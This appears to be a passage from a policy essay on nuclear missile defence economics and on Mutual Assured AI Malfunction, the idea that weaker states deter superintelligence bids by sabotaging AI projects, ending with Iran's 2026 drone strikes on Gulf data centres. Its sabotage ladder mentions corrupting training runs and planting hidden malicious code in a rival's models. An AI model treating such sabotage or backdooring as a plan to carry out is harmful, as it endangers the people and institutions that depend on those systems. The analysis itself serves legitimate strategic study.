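The attacker can widen the gap between the two improvements by adding cheap decoys. A defender that can't tell decoys from warheads has to fire at every object, so with 30 decoys per warhead it would need 1,550 interceptors even if each one were perfect. A defender that could tell them apart perfectly would need only the original 450 mediocre interceptors, however many decoys there were.

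Software that rules out decoys will occasionally misclassify a warhead as a decoy. If that happened to one warhead in a hundred, the defender's chance of stopping all 50 would drop from 91 to 55 per cent, and extra interceptors could not raise it above about 60 per cent. The defender could set the software to rule out fewer objects, but would then waste more interceptors on decoys.

AI could probably make better use of data from existing sensors. A heavy warhead may wobble or cool differently from a balloon, and radars can watch both for many minutes. But software has to learn these differences from examples. The physicists think that a state might need to flight-test decoys that imitate warheads, which would give the leader a chance to observe them. They think indoor tests could be adequate for a balloon that hides a warhead. The software might therefore have no examples of some tricks until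 a war. American tests have not supplied such examples, because any decoys they included were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference.

Sensors also limit the defence. The United States has one floating radar sharp enough to tell warheads from decoys, but its field of view is too narrow to watch several missiles at once. A newer radar in Alaska can watch several, though in less detail. Current kill vehicles can receive little information from either radar after separating from their boosters.

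### The cost-exchange ratio

Suppose a weaker state adds one missile with one warhead, at an invented cost of $50 million. The interceptors now in service cost about $70 million each, so the nine needed to offset it would cost $630 million. The cost-exchange ratio, which is the leader's spending divided by the weaker side's, would be about 13 to 1. If the missile also carried ten convincing decoys that cost $1 million in all, the leader would need 99 interceptors costing $6.9 billion, and the ratio would be about 136 to 1. Even if AI cut the leader's costs tenfold, as AI Frontiers forecasts, the ratio with decoys would still be about 14 to 1.

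New interceptors cost more. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on 31 Next Generation Interceptors, 10 of them for testing, or about $580 million each. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* gives a lower estimate of about $15 billion for a field of 60 interceptors, plus $410 million a year to run it. Building the field and running it for 20 years would cost nearly $390 million per interceptor.

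Even if interceptors cost more than the warheads they are meant to stop, a rich country may be able to afford enough of them to defend against a poor one. Nine of the existing interceptors for each of North Korea's 60 warheads would cost about $38 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion for a single year, so the United States could afford that if the warheads had no good decoys. The same coverage against 1,000 Chinese warheads would cost $630 billion.

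### The record of the existing system

GMD has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. In 20 tests between 1999 and the physicists' review, it destroyed the target 11 times. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly lie between 32 and 77 per cent. The defender would need 16 interceptors per warhead at the lower rate, or five at the higher, to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 50 warheads in an attack.

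The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. In every successful test, the Pentagon had chosen the time so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. GMD has never been tested against several missiles at once, and only one test has fired more than one interceptor at a target. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures.

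The Pentagon's testing office concluded that GMD has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may have some capability against the simplest attacks, but they judge that it would probably be ineffective in battle and expect this to remain so for 15 years.

Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, and about half of them failed on their own. The physicists estimate that, even with advance warning from Iran, Israeli and American defences stopped only 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles were much slower than intercontinental ones and flew shorter distances. A defence that stopped 80 per cent of 50 nuclear warheads would still let ten through.

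The United States could add to GMD with interceptors on warships. In November 2020 a ship near Hawaii used one to destroy a target with intercontinental range, although under very favourable conditions. The physicists calculate that planned ships could carry scores or hundreds of these interceptors, which together with GMD's would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. The ships' interceptors have the same difficulty with decoys as GMD's.

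The Next Generation Interceptor, which will carry several kill vehicles, is not yet in service. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that it passed two tests in the summer after an 18-month delay caused by motor problems. Several kill vehicles on one rocket would let the defender shoot at more decoys, but wouldn't help it tell them from warheads.

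### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a much larger defence in January 2025, at first called "Iron Dome for America". The order called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during the boost phase. Hitting a missile that early destroys all its warheads at once, before it has released any decoys, so the defender doesn't have to tell warheads from decoys.

Interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. The physicists calculate that a single shot at one Hwasong-15, a North Korean missile that burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds, requires at least 400 interceptors in orbit. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, so a shot at it requires at least 1,600. Against ten missiles launched together, the numbers rise to about 4,000 for the Hwasong-15 and 16,000 for the Hwasong-18.

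Interceptor flight time roughly accounts for the fourfold difference. If it takes 60 seconds to detect a launch and fire, an interceptor has 229 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 110 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of its flight time, so each satellite covers about a quarter as much ground against the faster-burning Hwasong-18.

Another 30 seconds of human deliberation would leave only 80 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18 and nearly double the number of satellites needed. AI could avoid that delay by confirming launches quickly. But the physicists already assume almost automatic firing, so AI could bring a real system closer to their minimum number of satellites but not much below it. Automatic firing would also be dangerous, because the defender would have to intercept many North Korean missiles over China, and stray interceptors could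 come down in China or Russia.

In May 2026 the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system meeting the order's goals would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, more than 60 per cent of that would pay for 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage ten missiles at once. CBO assumed two shots at each missile, which would require 20 interceptors within reach. That means 390 in orbit for every one within reach, close to the physicists' figure of 400 for a slow-burning missile.

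Each satellite would last about five years, so the United States would need roughly 30,000 of them over the 20 years, at about $22 million each. The orbiting layer would cost $743 billion, or $74 billion for each of the ten missiles in the salvo. If a rival added an eleventh missile, the United States would need about 780 more satellites.

Supporters think space-based interceptors are more practical now than in the 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme ran into high costs and technical problems. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) suggests that they may now be viable, and the head of the US Space Force, General Chance Saltzman, has said he is confident that American industry can solve the technical problems. But cheaper launches alone would not make the system affordable. CBO already assumed a launch price of $500 per kilogram, lower than typical prices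 today, and launches still made up less than 5 per cent of the total cost. AI might lower the cost of building the satellites, which affects the total much more.

In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Stein, Lewis and Lair object that the system would be expensive but also brittle, and that Russia and China could readily counter it. Going by CBO's numbers, a rival might do so by disabling the 20 or so satellites within reach of its launch sites, then firing its missiles before others moved into place.

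The Pentagon has not published its design for Golden Dome. It puts the cost at about $185 billion over ten years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO thinks the Pentagon either plans a smaller system or will pay for some of it from other parts of the defence budget.

By late 2026 companies were building parts of Golden Dome and testing them on the ground, including tests by SpaceX and Northrop Grumman in August (Mullick, 2026, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*). The Space Force aims to demonstrate an orbiting interceptor by 2028.

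Golden Dome's funding is less certain. A 2025 law provided about $25 billion for air and missile defence, and by August 2026 the programme's head said that the Pentagon had committed 90 per cent of Golden Dome's funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The administration asked for $17 billion more through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee instead offered $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget. The committee argued that depending on reconciliation threatened the programme's success, according to *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that the programme's head warned it would probably end without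 more money.

### North Korea, China and Russia as targets

CBO's illustrative design also includes three ground sites with 60 midcourse interceptors each, or 180 in total. The table shows how many warheads would get past them if a tenth of each rival's warheads survived a first strike. It uses SIPRI's figures for the stockpiles of North Korea and China and for Russia's deployed warheads. The survival rate and the 50 per cent kill chance are invented.

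| State | Surviving warheads | Land with no decoys | Land with one decoy each | Land with ten decoys each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 6 | 0 | 0 | about 1 |
| China | 62 | about 9 | 24 | 54 |
| Russia | 180 | 90 | 135 | 172 |

On these assumptions, Russia's surviving arsenal would be devastating with or without decoys, and China could also destroy many cities. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its design with their current forces, but it was considering a large attack by intact forces, so its conclusion is little evidence of what either country could do after a first strike.

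North Korea is in a much weaker position. The physicists estimated that it had more than a dozen liquid-fuelled missiles able to reach at least part of the continental United States, as well as newer solid-fuelled ones. If it launched ten missiles with one warhead each, and today's 44 interceptors worked as often as in tests, they would have about a 66 per cent chance of stopping all ten. One convincing decoy on each missile would cut the chance to 10 per cent. But if a first strike had destroyed five of the ten missiles, the chance would be 81 per cent even with the decoys. A 19 per cent risk of losing a city might still deter Washington, but improvements in American interceptors or sensors would reduce that risk.

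### The replies already under way

The simplest response to missile defence is to build more warheads, as China is doing. If its stockpile grew from 620 to 1,000 and a tenth survived, 100 warheads instead of 62 would face the 180 interceptors. Even without decoys, about 30 would land instead of nine, so an arsenal 60 per cent larger would do more than three times as much damage.

Many missiles can also carry several warheads and decoys. Russia has announced the Sarmat, a heavy missile that can carry many of both. In June 2024 North Korea tested what it described as a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, although South Korean video suggests that the test failed. Extra warheads and decoys do not protect a missile during the boost phase, when a working Golden Dome could shoot it down. Salvos, evasive manoeuvres during the ascent and solid-fuel missiles that burn for less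 time would help more.

Russia, China and North Korea have also tested hypersonic gliders. A rocket carries the glider up and releases it. The glider then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, where GMD's interceptors can't hit it because they work only in space. An orbiting interceptor could still attack the glider during the boost phase, while the rocket is carrying it.

A fractional orbital system sends a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a full orbit. It can approach from any direction, including the south, whereas GMD's radars and interceptors are positioned for missiles coming from the north. China reportedly tested a glider on an orbital path in the summer of 2021.

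Two Russian weapons do not travel through space. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a nuclear engine that gives it the range to fly around defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead to a coastal target. Both would take much longer to arrive than a ballistic missile, but that matters little for retaliation against cities. A defender that found Burevestnik in time might shoot it down with aircraft or short-range interceptors, but neither GMD nor Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors could stop Poseidon. The two weapons also give Russia some insurance against a single breakthrough in missile defence.

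China may also be preparing to fight in orbit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) recounts Reuters reports that the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a weapon at a missile launched from Earth in October 2026. It is unclear whether the test succeeded, and the tracking company LeoLabs found too little evidence to link the satellite's movements to the test. Such a weapon might also attack American interceptor satellites.

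These countermeasures are strong enough to preserve Russia's threat of retaliation, and probably China's if enough of its larger force survives a first strike. They help North Korea least because, although it can add decoys cheaply, it has few missiles to carry them and no equivalent of Russia's Poseidon torpedo. A weaker state's best protection against missile defence is to ensure that more of its missiles survive, because each additional one leaves the leader fewer interceptors for the rest.

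The weaker side also has to start early, because major weapons take a decade or more to develop and deploy. The physicists point out that a defence protects a country decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but rivals start to react as soon as they expect it to be built. Golden Dome may therefore lead China and Russia to build more weapons even if Congress never pays for the interceptors.

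## Sabotaging the leader's AI development

A weaker state that doubts its missiles would get through can threaten the leader's AI projects instead of its cities. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes building a stable peace on that threat, an arrangement named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

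Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. A state that alone had it might develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, perhaps including defences that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. The three therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and think the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from starting one.

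### From spying to missile strikes

The proposed attacks range from espionage to open hostilities. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds others, including attacks by hired criminals and a nuclear explosion high above the leader's territory. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The table gives examples in rough order of severity.

| Step | Example | Effect on the project |
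|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No damage, but theft narrows the gap |
| Covert degradation | Corrupting a training run | Lost progress, until developers return to a clean copy |
| Deniable physical sabotage | Paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or grid connections | An outage until repairs are finished |
| Conventional strikes | Missiles against data centres and power supplies | Lost hardware until the leader rebuilds |
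| High-altitude nuclear explosion | An electromagnetic pulse that wrecks electronics over a wide area | Years of delay, with enormous damage beyond AI |

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis gives two reasons for starting with mild attacks. Doing so gives the leader several chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether a mild attack is enough.

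MAIM's proponents also want states to keep their AI projects visible and easy to attack. They propose that governments discuss which projects they could not tolerate, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, accept inspections, and avoid protecting projects so heavily that only a missile could stop them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as the activity worth stopping. They call it an intelligence recursion.

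### Whether sabotage is punishment

Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are denial, because wrecking the project does the leader little harm beyond the loss of the project itself. Abecassis classes attacks on the project as denial and attacks on targets unrelated to AI as punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. There, the stronger state carried out the sabotage. A weaker state would have to sabotage a rival with better defences and more ways to retaliate.

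Denial on its own has to work almost every time. Suppose dominance is worth V to the leader, the bid costs K more than the leader would spend on AI anyway, and sabotage defeats the bid with probability p. The bid is worth making if

(1 − p)V > K

If V is 1,000 and K is 50, sabotage has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter. K is probably small compared with V, because companies would build most of the data centres anyway for commercial reasons. If sabotage would succeed only half the time, the weaker state would also have to threaten separate damage with an expected cost to the leader of more than 450.

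Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a similar objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary. A leader loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that races regardless, because protecting the project would use up money and talent and the attacks would steer the leader towards less alarming research. They also doubt that a state would keep going no matter what once it expected the attacks to grow more severe. That last argument relies on punishment, because the leader would be afraid of the war that escalation could lead to.

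Denial is a more credible threat than nuclear retaliation. A government that sabotages a rival's bid for dominance might save itself, so it has a reason to carry out the threat, whereas nuclear retaliation can't bring back lost cities.

A weaker state has to sabotage the leader's AI development before the leader turns its AI into military power, when the weaker state may still be unsure that it faces any threat. Nuclear retaliation, by contrast, follows an unmistakable attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) therefore reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence held because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM a state protects itself by striking before its rival gains that power.

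### Red lines

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and thinks MAIM is weakest on the first three. These require that the leader cannot get what it wants without crossing the red line, that rivals can monitor the line, and that everyone knows where it is.

An intelligence recursion is a very late point at which to draw the line. Some researchers think one could run its course too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. Before that, each new model speeds up AI research a little more, so a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rivals also can't easily single out the dangerous models, because a model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow considerably after training as people build better tools around it.

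Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

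The comparison with power grids supports deterrence in AI less than it seems to. A national blackout would be obvious within minutes, so the only doubt would be about the response. With AI research, the rival would also have to work out whether anything had happened. The grid's safety is also weak evidence that deterrence works, since few states have had much to gain from attacking it in peacetime.

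They add that if talks fail to make the line clear, the first acts of sabotage can show the leader that it has gone too far. In the same essay, they argue that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it. The second claim is true of denial, because sabotage can wreck a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. But an anonymous malfunction can't serve as a warning, because the leader might take it for a software bug or blame the wrong country. A saboteur that wants to send a message therefore has to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

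The proposal also uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, the state would have to threaten targets it can already see, including some with no clear link to dangerous AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the pressure of mutual sabotage to lead states towards inspections over time. This is plausible between near-equals who each want to see into the other's projects, but a state far behind has much less to offer in return for inspections.

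Abecassis would move the line earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering many chips in one place. Rivals could see these activities much more easily. But a weaker state would then be demanding that the leader hold back a large and profitable industry, which gives the leader more reason to refuse.

### What a rival can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. A specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said that commercial satellite images and announcements of chip purchases are enough to follow their construction. Their electricity use also makes them stand out. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts.

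Smaller projects are easier to conceal. The same report estimates that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster as powerful as those 100,000 chips would need only 10 megawatts after about five and a half years, and would be one of many sites of that size. This would make a project of a fixed size easier to hide, but the largest projects keep growing. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret cluster of that scale on the seabed is technically feasible but very hard to maintain, and that disguising one as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

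Even a rival that finds the data centre may not learn much about the work inside. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, which the operator can cut off from the internet. Power records help only if the electricity company cooperates, which it's unlikely to do for a hostile state. The rival has to get any other information from spies, leaks and stolen files.

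In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power is a poor guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model it had built for much less than American companies were spending, partly through better algorithms. Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies, and that the work is spread across many laboratories and sites. He also argues that spying raises tension, because the access it requires also lets a rival steal the technology.

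Arnold worries that a state may miss a real bid and lose its independence, or mistake a stockpile of chips for a bid and attack a programme meant to provide ordinary cloud computing. The second mistake could be common. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real bid in a given year is 5 per cent, and that a rival's intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of years with a bid and 10 per cent of years without one. About seven in ten alarms would then be false.

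Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the danger would exist in any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair comparison of risks, but it doesn't make the deterrent work, because here too the leader is deterred only by the extra chance of attack that a bid brings. In the example, a bid raises that chance by 70 percentage points if every alarm leads to an attack. If the rival could see only buildings and would raise the alarm 60 per cent of the time whether or not the leader made a bid, the bid would add nothing to the leader's risk.

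### How much time sabotage buys

Developers watch a large training run closely and save copies of the model as it proceeds, so they can return to the last good copy if an attack corrupts the run. Attacks on hardware struggle to reach enough of the chips. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, and AI chips come in several kinds and belong to many organisations. In two tabletop exercises he has joined, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He has yet to see sabotage or even missile strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

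Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, likewise point out that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that algorithms and chips would also keep improving during a campaign of sabotage, until developers could match today's best models without huge data centres. They think deterrence could slow AI but not stop it permanently.

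The length of the delay depends on how often attacks succeed and how much progress each one destroys. Suppose a project needs 12 months of undisturbed work and an attack succeeds every four months. If each attack destroys one month of progress, the project takes 15 months. If each destroys three months of progress, it takes three years. The attacks prevent the project from ever finishing only if each one destroys all the progress made since the last.

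A short delay can still matter to a rival that is close behind. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so a six-month setback to American AI would nearly close the gap if China's own work continued. If American sabotage also delayed China by six months, as in the tabletop exercises, the gap would not change.

Delaney suggests that a rival could limit the leader's advantage with fewer resources by planting hidden malicious code in the leader's models, or merely claiming that it had. The leader might then be afraid to put the models to military use, which the rival fears most. But the leader could easily dismiss a claim without proof, and proof would help it find the code, just as revealing a breach of a nuclear command network helps the victim close it.

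### The risk of war

The RAND commentary's most serious objection was that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. As Mazarr restates the argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure enough of its intelligence to justify starting a war. Each would study the other's research with growing suspicion, and Rehman and colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

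Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from superintelligence, and that MAIM gives states a more orderly way to deal with it. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change, as it did about nuclear deterrence, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation.

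That depends on how suddenly a decisive lead would appear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to advance much faster in some fields than in others. Even a large scientific lead would take years to become a military one, because people would still have to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. On that view, no state would face a moment when it must attack or submit. If AI rapidly improved itself, states would face such a moment, and Hendrycks and Khoja would be right that the danger would exist whether or not anyone had heard of MAIM.

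Governments also have to believe in the danger before they'll risk a war over it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese expert opinion describe a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy counts as much as having the best model. Such attitudes make war less likely but also make the threat of sabotage less believable.

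Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that the scheme depends on several uncertain steps. If the first were only 35 per cent likely, the combined chance would fall to about 13 per cent.

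### What formal models add

In most of the recent game-theoretic models of AI races, players choose whether or how fast to develop AI but cannot attack each other's projects. These models still help show where sabotage would matter.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a possible AI disaster has no effect on a player's decision to race. Waiting does not reduce the chance of disaster, since the rival can cause one anyway, so the expected harm is the same whether the player races or waits. A penalty that fell only on a player who raced would count against racing, and sabotage could be that penalty if it were likely and severe enough.

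*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is about two firms that can agree to develop AI at a safe fraction g of full speed. If one cheats, the other finds out after a delay L and goes back to racing. In the model, α is the rate at which a firm's own full-speed work adds to its value and β the rate at which its rival's full-speed work reduces it. Racing also brings a risk of catastrophe. There are roughly three cases:

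- If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is what both firms gain by racing together, the agreement fails however quickly they detect cheating.
- If the risk is above (1 − g)α, which is what one firm gains by racing while the other keeps its word, the agreement can hold however slow detection is.
- In between, it can hold only if L is short enough.

If g is one half, α is 60 per cent a year and β is 40 per cent, the two thresholds are 10 and 30 per cent a year. With a constant 20 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe and a 30 per cent discount rate, the agreement can hold if the firms detect cheating within about 2.9 years. If AI progress, risk and discounting all ran ten times as fast, that limit would shrink to about three and a half months, which supports Arnold's worry about speed. An attack on the cheater's project might deter more strongly than a return to racing, and so allow slower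 detection, but the firms in the model cannot attack each other. Even when the agreement can hold, the model has another stable outcome in which both firms race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, and calculates how harmful racing must be before different combinations of those choices serve their self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler payoff table. To represent the case for racing, they give each state 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 4 if it races alone. If sabotage cut a lone racer's payoff to 2, it would have to succeed more than half the time to deter racing. They doubt that winning would bring complete dominance, so they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Even a small chance of a worse result would then deter racing. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers,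 but the ranking of the payoffs shows that sabotage deters best when the leader doesn't expect racing to bring dominance, which is also when rivals have least need to stop it.

### States that are far behind

Most of the debate is about the United States and China, which are close competitors. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason to resort to sabotage, because it can't compete in AI by other means. Russia would need to be able to monitor the leader's projects and reach them, and to keep doing both.

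A rival can easily see the leader's AI facilities, since anyone can buy satellite images. Understanding the research is harder for a country with no leading laboratory of its own, though the openness of American companies helps. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories in 2025 as remarkably lax, and Arnold thinks Western laboratories are much easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones.

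Sabotaging the leader's AI projects will become harder if the leader uses its AI for defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a well-funded project to assign many AI systems to finding and repairing its software flaws, and to improve its physical security and surveillance as the stakes rise. A wider AI gap lowers the weaker state's chances of a successful cyberattack. The weaker state can cut cables or bribe an employee without advanced AI, but such an operation is hard to repeat once the leader has caught the people involved.

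Spreading the work across sites makes sabotage harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports growing success with training spread over many smaller clusters. A saboteur with an independent 70 per cent chance of getting into each of five sites would have only a 17 per cent chance of getting into all of them. A flaw in software that every site uses could expose them all at once, so the saboteur would do better to attack that software than the buildings.

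*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a balance based on sabotage stays stable only while AI projects are highly visible and vulnerable. Projects probably meet both conditions now, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. If better security prevented milder forms of sabotage, a weaker state would be left with missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this especially dangerous, because a government might fire on a data centre it wrongly believed to hold the most advanced project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

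Successful sabotage would not necessarily make a state far behind the leader safe. If Russia delayed American AI by a year, China might take the lead, and Russia would then have to sabotage China too or trust it. Stealing a model may help such a state more, since it improves the state's own position. But running a model on a large scale takes many chips, and Delaney notes that even China might not have enough to compete if it had a model as good as the American one.

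### The leader's answer

The leader can also deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. A weaker state gains from sabotage only if the harm it avoids is greater than the harm it expects from retaliation. Suppose it counts domination by the leader as a loss of 100. An attack that cut the chance of domination by 30 percentage points would be worth 30 to it, and one that delayed the project and cut the chance by 5 points would be worth 5. An expected loss of 10 from retaliation would deter the second attack but not the first. Doubts about whether sabotage works therefore weaken the threat in two ways, because the leader has less to fear from an attack and the weaker state has less reason to launch one.

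The leader could threaten much harsher retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its projects and hides their progress, though they admit this is risky. A defender of MAIM who commented on their essay agreed that a threat of all-out retaliation might work and called it "effective hardening", but thought it would be destabilising.

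A nuclear-armed saboteur has some protection from punishment, because the leader has to consider how the saboteur might respond. A country without nuclear weapons has little protection, so the threat of sabotage depends partly on the threat of nuclear retaliation. If the leader became able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, it would also have less to fear from punishing that rival for sabotage.

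Washington has not yet announced a policy on such attacks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*, and the experts put a national AI deterrence strategy among the ten most important priorities. The strategy would cover the theft of model weights as well as sabotage. It would include a detailed, largely classified plan for officials and a short, deliberately vaguer public statement. Several of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, though this recommendation is mainly for government to carry out.

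Responses such as economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences might discourage theft and minor sabotage. They would do little against a government that feared for its survival, or against Russia and North Korea, which already live under heavy sanctions. Private ownership also complicates the strategy, because a foreign government may not know whether Washington would treat an attack on a company's data centre as an attack on the country. And a public list of what the United States would defend could show its rivals what is most valuable and most vulnerable.

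Other proposals rely on the ability to absorb an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) wants the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr would disperse and protect AI infrastructure while formally promising not to attack China's. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, under which both sides leave their projects exposed. Protecting the leader's infrastructure would make it safer from sabotage, but a weaker state would lose one of its few means of pressure and receive only the leader's promise not to attack.

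The value of a leading state's promise of restraint depends on how much its rivals already fear it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. If those adversaries were sure that the United States would win and then abuse its position, reassuring them would take great effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, reassurance might keep their fear below the level at which they would start a war.

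Delaney doubts that any promise Washington made beforehand could bind it once it had such power. He raises the possibility of building the promise into the AI, by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to limit itself that much. Its rivals would also need to check that the AI had the rule and that every other model did too, which would take far more access than they could get by spying.

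## Striking data centres and other costly targets: the 2026 Iran war

When MAIM's proponents included missile strikes on data centres in their ladder of attacks in March 2025, the idea was hypothetical. A year later Iran was hitting American data centres in the Gulf with drones. Iran has no nuclear weapons and trails far behind in AI. It was trying to punish the United States and its partners for attacking it, not to stop a bid for superintelligence. The war is therefore the best real case so far of a much weaker state trying to punish the AI leader.

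### From February to December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran replied the same day with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also blocked most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* gives an early Emirati count of 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones fired at the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

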